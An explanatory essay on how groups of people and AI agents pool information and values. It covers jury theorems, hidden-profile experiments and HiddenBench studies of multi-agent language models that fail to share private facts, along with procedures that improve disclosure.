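# Do tightly connected groups of people and AI systems pool knowledge and values well?

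## What good aggregation means and how groups are connected

Aggregation turns the separate information, estimates or preferences of a group's members into one group judgment. A jury aggregates when it reaches a verdict, and so does a team of doctors when it agrees on a diagnosis. Until recently, the members of such groups were all people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part too, as private advisers, note-takers and moderators. Some act and communicate as members in their own right and are usually called AI agents. A *mixed group* is one whose members or channels of communication include both people and AI systems.

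Suppose a university committee of three must choose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each member has seen only part of the file and consults an AI assistant whose advice nobody else sees. Another assistant reads the committee's chat and posts summaries for everyone. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly this setup, except that each group had at most one of the two kinds of assistant. Offices already use both kinds. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Tag, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, works in the public channels of the chat program Slack, in view of the whole team, while Salesforce's Slackbot serves individual users in private. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, adds that Claude Tag can follow a conversation and decide when to join it.

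The assistants add links within the committee, so a fact that one member knows can reach the others sooner, and so can a mistake. If the shared summary omits one member's doubt about a candidate, the other two may never consider it. If the private assistants all run on the same model, the members' three opinions may all come from that model. The question is whether linking people and AI systems more closely improves a group's conclusions, including those about the goals AI should have, or whether it spreads shared errors and silences dissent.

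### Four jobs a group may have

What counts as good aggregation depends on what the group is trying to do. Our committee's most obvious job is to pool facts. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, each candidate had ten rated attributes, and every member saw six of them, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. A group pools facts well if it judges as well as people who each have all the facts from the start, which is called the full-information benchmark. This benchmark is hardest to meet in a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts.

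Suppose the committee also wants to know how much grant money a candidate will raise in five years. No file contains the answer, so members can only guess, and the group's job is to average the guesses so that errors in opposite directions cancel. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) retells the classic case of Francis Galton's county fair, where some 800 fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox and their average came within 1% of the truth. The standard here is distance from the true value. A useful comparison is the independent vote, meaning the average or majority of the answers members give before any discussion. Discussion improves accuracy only if the group's answer after talking is closer to the truth than the independent vote.

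Searching for solutions is a different task. A team designing a teaching timetable, or a model that predicts student drop-out, can score each attempt and copy whatever scores best. Success depends on how close the group's final solution comes to the best one available, and sometimes on how quickly the group reaches it. Centola points out that research on problem-solving and research on averaging developed separately, with opposite views of communication. Problem-solving researchers thought communication was necessary and studied how to arrange it, while many researchers who studied averaging saw it as a contaminant and looked for ways to remove it.

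Even if the committee members have every fact and agree on every forecast, one may still care most about teaching, another about research, and the third about bringing in a neglected subject. More information will not settle this disagreement. Combining such differing preferences or moral views into one rule, ranking or statement is value aggregation, and its results cannot be checked against a known correct answer. The mathematics of group accuracy requires a correct answer that does not depend on who is in the group or how it decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), both the existence and the nature of such facts are controversial for moral judgments. The entry adds that even if moral facts do not exist apart from human agreement, the mathematics could still apply to a standard that a society had constructed before the vote. Often, though,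 the problem is that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a choice can be right on one reading and wrong on the other.

Centola adds that voting may aim to balance competing interests fairly and peacefully rather than to find a best answer. An experimenter can therefore grade a group on a hidden profile but cannot grade it in the same way on what AI systems should value. On the values question, the experimenter can instead check whether every view counted, whether minority positions survived and whether members accept the outcome. People can reasonably disagree about how much each of these matters.

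Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, use a wider classification that covers competition, coordination, cooperation, the spread of information or behaviour, and collective decision-making. The four jobs above fall mostly within the last category. They warn that a structure that helps with one task can hurt with another, and that a finding well established for one task may be untested for the next. So a result about averaging guesses is weak evidence about settling values.

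### What "tightly connected" means

Network researchers draw a group as points joined by links, where a link means that two members can exchange information directly. *Density* is the share of possible links that exist. *Path length* is the fewest links a message must cross between two members, usually averaged over all pairs. A *hub* is a member with many more links than the others. The table compares three ways of connecting ten members.

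| Arrangement | Links | Density | Average path length | Most links held by one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: each member talks to two neighbours | 10 | 22% | 2.8 | 2 |
| One hub linked to the other nine | 9 | 20% | 1.8 | 9 |
| Fully connected: everyone sees everyone | 45 | 100% | 1 | 9 |

The hub arrangement has fewer links than the ring and puts its members closer together, but almost everything passes through one of them. A shared assistant has a similar effect. If one is added to the ring and linked to all ten people, no two people are more than two steps apart. The average distance between people falls from 2.8 to 1.8, even though no direct links between them have been added.

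A group may be tightly connected because most of its possible links exist, because messages need few steps to get from one member to another, or because a hub links members who never speak to each other. How often members communicate also matters. Members who continually see each other's answers are more tightly connected than members who work alone and compare notes once a week, even if who talks to whom is the same. A group can have one of these properties without another. For example, a fully connected group has no formal hub, since all its members have equally many links, but Centola suggests that in a very large one the loudest or most charismatic members may dominate and act as hubs anyway.

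Mixed groups are more complicated because their links differ. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, links between AI agents can be fast and nearly lossless, while human attention limits how much passes between people and AI. The AI part of a mixed group can be far more tightly connected than a diagram of the links suggests, and it can reach agreement before the people have begun to look at alternatives.

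### Why independent judgments help

The oldest formal argument for asking many people is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member of the group has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that members are independent, meaning that learning one is right does not change the odds that another is. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

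If three members each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five members, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. The individual members are no more accurate in a larger group, but the majority is wrong only when more than half of them err at once, and independent errors rarely coincide in that many members.

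Both assumptions matter. On a question that misleads most people, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time in a group of three and about 25% of the time in a group of eleven.

Copying is the simplest way for independence to fail. In one classical model in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, each member of a group copies an opinion leader's judgment with some probability. If the other two members of the three-person group each copy the leader half of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the majority is right 61.2% of the time. Copying removes three quarters of the gain from voting, even though each individual is still right 60% of the time and all three still vote.

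Members' judgments can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lied, they will tend to be wrong together. A later version of the theorem allows for such common causes, and in it the majority's accuracy no longer approaches certainty as the group grows. If the shared evidence misleads members in one case out of ten and helps them in the other nine, no majority, however large, will be right more than 90% of the time. An AI assistant that everybody consults is also a common cause. How strongly such errors correlate in practice is an empirical question, with its own formula.

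Groups can still do better by talking than by staying isolated, because discussion can make each person more accurate even as it makes the group's members less independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, members who share what they know base their judgments on more similar sources, but each draws on a broader range of them. Suppose discussion turns three people into exact copies of one another, each now right 80% of the time. Their vote is no more accurate than one person's, but it still beats a majority vote of eleven independent members who are each right 60% of the time. Whether a new link helps therefore depends on how much the people it joins learn from each other and how much independence they lose.

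### Two expectations about closer linking

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, expects the exchange to be very favourable. In a 2026 essay for Big Think, Rosenberg observes that conversation works best among about four to seven people and becomes a series of monologues by ten or twelve. Polls reach more people but don't let them answer an argument or build on an idea. Rosenberg's model is a school of fish, in which each fish responds to a few neighbours and information spreads across the whole school because the neighbourhoods overlap. People cannot follow two conversations at once, so Rosenberg would have AI agents carry points between small discussion groups, choosing the points most likely to challenge the listeners. The hope is that this will produce a "collective superintelligence" that combines people's knowledge and also their "values, morals, sensibilities, and interests", with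 people still doing the deliberating, which Rosenberg thinks AI would otherwise replace.

Rosenberg also has money at stake. He founded and leads Unanimous AI, which announced its 40th patent in this area in July 2026 (Unanimous AI, 2026). The company sells a platform for such discussions, called Thinkscape, and has a US Air Force contract to build its technology into Microsoft Teams. His financial interest is a reason to look closely at the experiments behind the idea, though it doesn't refute the idea.

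Researchers on hybrid intelligence, the study of how to combine human and machine abilities, have a similar hope that isn't tied to a product. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have complementary abilities and can achieve more together than either can alone. AI can process far more data than any person can, while people supply context, such as a reason to adjust a machine's recommendation in an unusual case. On this view, the benefit comes from interaction between people and AI systems, so tallying their separate answers would not produce it.

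The opposite expectation is that close links will spread errors at least as well as insight, and that minority views will be lost first. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes dense networks as speeding agreement but possibly suppressing alternatives, and sparser networks as preserving diversity but slowing coordination. Córdova and colleagues list over-reliance on the assistant, disengagement from the decision and too-easy agreement among the risks of bringing AI into a group. Cui and Yasseri themselves later discussed the worry at some length in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). They cite evidence that using language models makes people's contributions more alike, so several AI-assisted opinions may be less varied than their number suggests. They also report a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations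 of people and AI did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses on decision tasks and larger gains on content-creation tasks. Yasseri and colleagues note that how far this applies to groups of several people depends on the task and on how members interact.

Hemmatian and colleagues try to say when each expectation should hold. They organise the evidence around two trade-offs: exploring for better answers versus exploiting the best one so far, and passing messages quickly versus spending effort on duplicates and cross-checks that catch mistakes. Fast, dense connections favour exploiting and speed, which suits easy problems better than hard ones. In a mixed group, it also matters who occupies which position. A person at the hub slows communication but can notice anomalies and take responsibility for the outcome. An AI system at the hub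 speeds communication up but, they predict, makes the group more likely to converge prematurely on hard problems, agreeing before it has brought out its information or examined the alternatives. They expect a few well-placed AI agents to help a group of people, but performance to fall once people become a minority. In their account, combining human and AI judgments helps only where the two tend to make different mistakes and people trust the machine neither too much nor too little.

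Several of these claims, including the one about AI hubs, are conjectures that Hemmatian and colleagues extend from all-human and all-AI groups to mixed ones. They caution that the direct evidence on mixed groups comes largely from small, short studies. Some of that evidence weakens the simplest form of the pessimistic case. They cite work by Shiiku and colleagues in which all-AI groups began with more varied creative output than mixed groups but lost that variety over successive rounds, while the mixed groups stayed diverse the longest.

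## Why human groups neglect privately held information

For forty years, psychologists have found that small groups talking around a table mostly discuss what everyone knew beforehand, and often leave out facts that would have changed their decision. This happens even though every member can speak directly to every other. The case for closer linking assumes that a fact known to one member will reach the others once they are connected, and these findings cast doubt on that assumption.

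### A hidden profile for three people

Suppose the hiring committee has narrowed its choice to two candidates, A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven matter equally. Anyone who had read the whole file would choose A, but the three members have read different parts of it. All three know the four facts that favour B and one that favours A. Each of the other six facts appears in only one member's papers.

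| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member 2 | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Member 3 | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, use this distribution to illustrate what discussion could achieve. If the three members vote independently, they all choose B, but if each first reads out two private facts, they will all see that A is ahead. Researchers now give similar problems to groups of AI agents, as in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025).

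Private facts do not always make this much difference. If each member had three facts for A and two for B, everyone would prefer A from the start, and the committee could choose correctly without pooling anything.

### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus put 228 students at Miami University into groups of four. Each group acted as a political caucus and had to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones.

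In 18 groups, every member received the complete descriptions. In another 21, each member's sheet had ten of the 16 attributes for each candidate, chosen to hide A's strengths and B's weaknesses. Each sheet listed two of A's eight positive attributes and all four negative ones, but all four of B's positive attributes and only one negative one. Together, the four sheets contained the complete descriptions. In the last 18 groups, A's strengths were also split up, but two members' sheets favoured B and the other two favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to force a fuller discussion.

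The students read their sheets, privately noted a preference, handed the sheets back and wrote down what they remembered. They then met, discussed the candidates and chose one. The experimenters had warned them all that other members might have different information.

Groups with complete descriptions chose A 83% of the time, but only seven of the 38 groups with partial descriptions that reached a decision (18%) did so. The groups designed to disagree did no better than the others. In the groups steered towards B, 25% of members favoured A before the discussion and 24% of groups chose A after it, so discussion had not improved their choices. Support for B among their members rose from 61% to 75%.

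Even the seven successes are weak evidence that discussion helped, because each of those groups happened to include at least two members who already favoured A. When the students listed what they remembered a second time, those who had started with partial descriptions recalled more of the winner's good points than before, and most of these points had been on everyone's sheet.

### The odds that a fact comes up

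Stasser and Titus explain part of this by chance alone. People in a meeting mention only some of what they know, and shared facts dominate the discussion even if nobody prefers them, because more people can bring them up. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact known to *n* members then comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, since it stays out only if all *n* fail to mention it. With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to four members comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one member 30% of the time.

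On the three-person committee, the same *p* gives each shared fact a 66% chance of surfacing. The discussion brings out an average of 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, so the candidates look about equal even though the full file favours A by seven to four. The facts mentioned favour A on average only once *p* exceeds about 0.38. If *p* is 0.9, the averages are 6.4 facts for A and 4.0 for B. A thorough discussion can therefore correct the bias in the papers, which a casual discussion tends to repeat.

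Forgetting limits how much information group members can share. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the 1985 task with students who earned more for choosing a better candidate. All 12 groups that kept their sheets during the discussion chose the best candidate, compared with 2 of the 18 that worked from memory. Members of those 18 groups recalled about a third of what they had read. Lightle and colleagues calculate that members would have needed to recall 58% for their group to have an even chance of choosing the best candidate, assuming that they forgot at random and shared everything they remembered.

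Shortening the task to seven attributes per candidate raised correct recall to 85%. The same calculation now predicted that groups would succeed 78% of the time, but they succeeded 35% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Lightle and colleagues trace most of the gap to false memories. If one member misremembers a shared fact, the others can correct it, but nobody else can correct a mistake about a private fact. Corrections therefore restore more of the evidence for the wrong candidate than for the right one. The chance to correct mistakes also gives groups a sensible reason to spend time on what everyone has already read.

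### When everyone has heard the facts

Missing facts are only part of the problem, because people can choose badly even after learning all of them. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this with people working alone in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Each participant read a partial file on the candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Hardly any of those whose partial file had favored the wrong candidate then chose the right one.

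Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, explain how people can discount a fact that conflicts with their beliefs even without any wish to be right. They check such a fact more closely, and close checking turns up more weaknesses. The fact then seems less reliable than one that fits their beliefs and was checked less closely.

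Their second experiment separated this effect from those of repetition and discussion. Participants chose among three candidates for a professorship, using either one complete list of facts or three partial lists that together contained all of them.

| How participants received the facts | Formed a preference from partial facts first? | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list, working alone | No | 87% |
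| Three partial lists at once, working alone | No | 78% |
| One partial list, then the other two, working alone | Yes | 25% |
| One partial list each, then discussion in threes | Yes | 7% of groups |
| Complete list each, then discussion in threes | No | 100% of groups |

The shared facts appeared on all three partial lists, so people who received the lists together read those facts three times. Their success rate was only slightly below that of people with the complete list, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Asking for a preference after the first list cut success from 78% to 25%, although everybody eventually had the same facts on paper. The samples were small, with 15 to 18 people in each individual condition and five groups with complete lists. The experimenters had also labelled the first list as the participant's own information, which may have led participants to give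 it more weight.

Faulmüller and colleagues then ask how well groups would do if this stubbornness were their only problem. Suppose three members have each heard all the information, and each has a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate. If one member who is right can always persuade the other two, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. If the majority decides, it succeeds 16% of the time. The real groups chose the best candidate 7% of the time. First preferences therefore explain nearly all of the failure if groups decide by majority, but if a member who is right can always persuade the others, much of the failure comes from the discussion itself.

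Repetition seems to do more harm when people listen than when they read. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played recorded descriptions of applicants for a shared flat to people sitting alone. One applicant had four good points and two bad ones, but the recording mentioned each good point once and the bad ones six times in all. Another had three of each, with seven mentions of the good points and three of the bad. Without repetition, people rated the first applicant 59 out of 100 and the second 46. With repetition, the ratings were 49 and 56. An explicit warning to ignore repeated statements did not restore the original order. The bias also appeared when one voice did all the repeating, so it did not depend on hearing a second speaker confirm a point. The participants in Faulmüller's experiment could study their lists for as long as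 they liked, which probably made duplicates easier to discount.

Learning what other members prefer can itself lead to worse decisions. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010). In the first, 28% of participants who read the preferences of fictitious colleagues solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who read no preferences. In the second, real groups succeeded 7% of the time when they stated their preferences before exchanging facts, and 40% when they exchanged facts first. Because the colleagues in the first experiment were fictitious, the result suggests that knowing others' preferences can do harm even when there is nobody to placate.

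The wish to agree also contributes to this neglect. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which groups with a norm of critical thinking outperformed groups with a norm of consensus. They also describe work in which people judged a partner more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported their own preference, and this approval encouraged the partner to mention more such facts.

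These findings also help explain why Lightle's groups did so well once they had their notes. Each attribute in that experiment came with a fixed rating and a cash value, so nobody could downplay an unwelcome fact. Faulmüller's participants had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, as members of most real committees do.

### Results across 65 studies

In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

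Nicholson and colleagues report two measures of how groups pool facts. *Information coverage* is how much of the members' private information the group brings out, and it correlated with decision quality at r = 0.56. *Discussion focus* is how far the group concentrates its talk on private information, and it correlated at 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that coverage accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus for about 6%. A group can therefore spend a lot of time on facts everyone already knows and still do well, provided it also covers the private ones. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly found that in three-person groups, the amount of unshared information members discussed was the only aspect of the discussion's content that decision quality depended on.

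Such correlations do not prove that coverage causes good decisions, since able or careful groups may both cover more information and decide better. But the link between sharing and performance holds well beyond this design. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) found it across 72 studies and 4,795 groups.

In the 2012 meta-analysis, larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone knew. The sampling formula predicts this. With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all eight members of a group comes up 94% of the time, while a private fact still has only a 30% chance. Moving a meeting into a chat channel does not by itself bring out what people know. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on group decisions in paediatric cardiology, the meta-analysis found that groups communicating by computer did as well as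 groups that met in person at sharing private facts and making decisions.

### Whether the tasks are rigged

Experimenters deliberately hide the facts that would reveal the best option. In real committees, private facts may just as often support the shared ones, and a group that ignores them then loses little. The experiments can't be used to estimate how common hidden profiles are, because the experimenters create them, and there seems to be no good count from real meetings. A success rate of 18% in these experiments therefore doesn't measure how often real committees choose well.

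The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that discussion adds little when members most need it. If each member's information already favors the right candidate, a vote before the meeting would work just as well. With a hidden profile, discussion could lead to a better choice than a vote, but in most groups it doesn't.

The failure occurs among professionals as well as students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. The best candidate for a management post had seven good points and three bad ones, while the other two had four good and six bad. Eight other board members who saw the full profiles all picked the best candidate. Only a fifth of the groups did, and groups usually chose the candidate most of their members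 had preferred beforehand. The members were still satisfied with how they had decided. *Zoom and its Discontents* cites evidence that clinical teams misdiagnose hidden-profile cases more often than comparable ones.

The boards and the 1985 students had to work from memory, but many real groups do not. Laboratory studies of strangers may also underestimate how well colleagues pool information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but when members held different clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information.

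### When groups do better than their members

Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that to decide better than its members could alone, a group must both discuss and process information intensively and without bias. Their model helps explain why some popular remedies disappoint. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, assigned each member to argue for a different candidate. The groups brought up more facts, but Nicholson and colleagues note that their decisions were no better. The procedure changed what members said but not how they weighed it. Coffeng and colleagues tried the same procedure on some of their boards and a list of pros and cons on others. Members who used either method felt they had weighed the arguments more carefully, but they chose no better.

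Nicholson and colleagues list other changes that have improved both the exchange of facts and the final choice: ranking all the options instead of just naming a favourite, telling members who holds which information, and including a member who genuinely disagrees. Their own remedy, having groups imagine that their decision had failed badly and work out why, also helped in a hiring task. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tests whether having a language model moderate the conversation can help.

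Members have more reason to ask for information when they know who has it. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) points out that a group can be unable to use a fact one member knows, because the others may not know whom to ask for it. If the hiring committee had a list of who had read which part of the file, its members would know where to look for the six missing facts about A, but they would still have to let those facts outweigh a first impression of B.

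## Whether groups of AI agents share private information

When AI agents simply talk, they leave out private facts much as people do and usually choose wrongly, even though they lack some of the weaknesses that stop people from pooling what they know. An agent's facts stay in its prompt, the text it receives as input, so it always has the kind of notes that helped the groups in Lightle's experiment. Agents do far better under a procedure that makes each one state facts before the group chooses.

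### The HiddenBench test

Most of the evidence comes from HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles that Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado built for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four village leaders must agree where to evacuate. They can reach West City by a bridge, East Town by a tunnel, and North Hill by a driveway or on foot. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill lacks privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails there. Each leader also has one private fact:

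- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single leader can rule out West City or East Town, because ruling out either one requires facts held by two people.

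Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts, and at most 20% of the time with partial facts and before any discussion. For models at least as capable as GPT-4.1, a wrong answer after discussion is therefore more likely to come from the discussion than from the difficulty of the task.

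These tasks leave less room for missed facts than the hiring committee's problem, where four of the six private facts would have been enough. GPT-4.1's instructions required the answer to be uncertain if any private fact was missing. If each of four private facts comes up independently with probability *p*, all four come up with probability *p*⁴, so *p* must be about 0.84 for the group to have an even chance of hearing all four.

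Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten discussions per task. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Almost every task has three options, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. The models had scored between 8% and 22% before discussion, so on average discussion only raised their accuracy from well below chance to about chance.

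The best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. GPT-5-Nano did no better after discussion than before it. A version of GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible scored 75 points lower after discussion than when given all the facts. A model's skill at solving the puzzles alone did not predict how well it pooled facts.

For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the three tasks they had written to 24 groups of four people recruited online. Each group had 15 minutes to chat.

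| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for the people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The comparison used only three tasks, groups of strangers and one model, which is too little evidence to rank people against AI, but discussion clearly left much of the gap open for both.

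### Why the facts stay out

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to mention the facts or failing to use them by making each agent state everything it knew in its first message on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they were shared, unlike most of the people in Faulmüller's experiment, who still chose wrongly after reading every fact. The starting figures are oddly low, given that Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55% on the full set of tasks, so the final accuracies are more reliable evidence than the size of the increases.

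Li and colleagues also tried adding an agent that summarised after each round what the others had disclosed, though it could not supply facts that nobody had stated. With this agent, GPT-4.1 reached only 24.1%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 71.3%.

In the transcripts, the stronger models acknowledged new information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. Weaker models settled on East Town too early. Some of them may also have disagreed without saying so, a problem that *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tests on HiddenBench and other tasks.

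The prompt discouraged agents from sharing what they knew. It told them to keep each message to one or two sentences, which left little room for seemingly minor details, such as a truck. It also didn't tell them that the others had different facts, whereas the students in the 1985 experiment were warned about this. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, accuracy on the three hand-written tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. Telling them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% that agents with all the facts achieved. Asking agents to cooperate or to reason step by step made almost no difference.

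Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The samples are too small to show which length is best, but all three scores were far below the score with all the facts.

Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. The trend is rough, because groups of six gained more than groups of five, each size had its own tasks, and sizes above four had only five tasks each. But it does fit the tasks, since larger groups have more private facts to share. If each private fact comes up 80% of the time, a group of three hears all of its facts 51% of the time and a group of seven only 21%.

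Telling some agents to argue against the others affected models very differently. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23.3% to 49.2%, but two or more helped it less. GPT-5-mini never succeeded without a dissenter and reached about 36% with two or three. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was highest, at 58.3%, when all four agents dissented. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 88.9% on these tasks without dissenters but only 30.6% with one. An assigned dissenter objects whether or not it has anything new to say, so it can stop a group from agreeing too soon but can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

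### Procedures for bringing facts out

Li and colleagues then designed a two-stage procedure that doesn't mention private facts. In the two-round exchange stage, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the decision stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash 72.7% and the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 74.3%. All three had scored below 18% without the procedure.

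GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash did even better when they had to state everything, so some private facts probably still went unsaid or came too late. The procedure also benefits from how little each agent knows. By the counts in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), a HiddenBench agent starts with about five facts on average, one of them private. Stating one or two facts in each of two rounds therefore covers two to four of them. An agent with a 200-page file would first have to find the facts that matter and then guess which of them the others lack. *TeamGym* (2026) measures the difficulty of finding the facts separately, by comparing teams whose members receive only the key facts with teams that must find the same facts in longer documents.

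A procedure can also adapt to the discussion. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that chooses after each message who speaks next and for what purpose. All agents report how probable they think each option is. The controller uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added a new fact, and whether confidence has grown without evidence. It can then ask an agent to challenge the favourite, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact or share the information it has. The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs are furthest from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

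Across 12 models, accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 26% when agents simply took turns to 83% with a controller that followed fixed rules. A language model acting as the controller did slightly worse. When one kind of request was removed at a time, accuracy fell most without the request that brings quiet agents into the discussion. Single agents with all the facts averaged about 70%, less than the controlled groups. But they had no discussion in which to work through the evidence in stages, so their lower score does not mean that scattering the facts helped.

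Babu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the controller. Before each message, the system tries out the possible requests and scores the resulting state of the discussion. *Regret* is the difference between the best available score and the score of the controller's proposed request. The system calculates a threshold from the regrets in earlier discussions. With 99 earlier discussions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest regret. In a new discussion of the same kind, the proposal's regret has at least a 90% probability of staying within the threshold. The system replaces any proposal whose regret exceeds it.

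The guarantee applies to a score that rewards confidence, agreement and new evidence, so a proposal can have low regret and still lead the group to a wrong answer. It also covers only one round at a time. The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the guarantee, since the fixed rules average 82% with the same 12 models even without the step that replaces proposals.

All these discussions were fully connected. In *Proxifield*, Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a fully connected arrangement with a sparser one. In the first, agents posted updates to a shared board that everyone read. In the second, each agent stated what it planned and what it needed to know, and software sent its message to only one or two others, such as an agent that seemed to have the missing information. With the largest of three Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, the board scored 78% on HiddenBench and the sparser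 arrangement scored 79% to 81%. With the smallest, the board scored 77% and the sparser arrangement 63%, probably because weaker agents were worse at working out what to ask.

Both versions beat HiddenBench's ordinary discussion at every model size, even though ordinary discussion has as many links as the board. On these tasks, what the agents had to write mattered more than how densely they were connected. But the groups had only three or four members, so even one or two links each made a fairly dense network.

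Developers can also train models to share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the option with the highest total. The game is simple enough for a program to calculate how each message changes the probability that listeners should give to the right option. Sharing a rating that doubles this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits, one for each listener, while repeating a rating that everyone already knows is worth nothing.

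After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 64% to 75% on HiddenBench, which was not part of the training. It also disclosed 74% of its private facts, up from 69%. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised its HiddenBench score to 67%.

### What messages and summaries leave out

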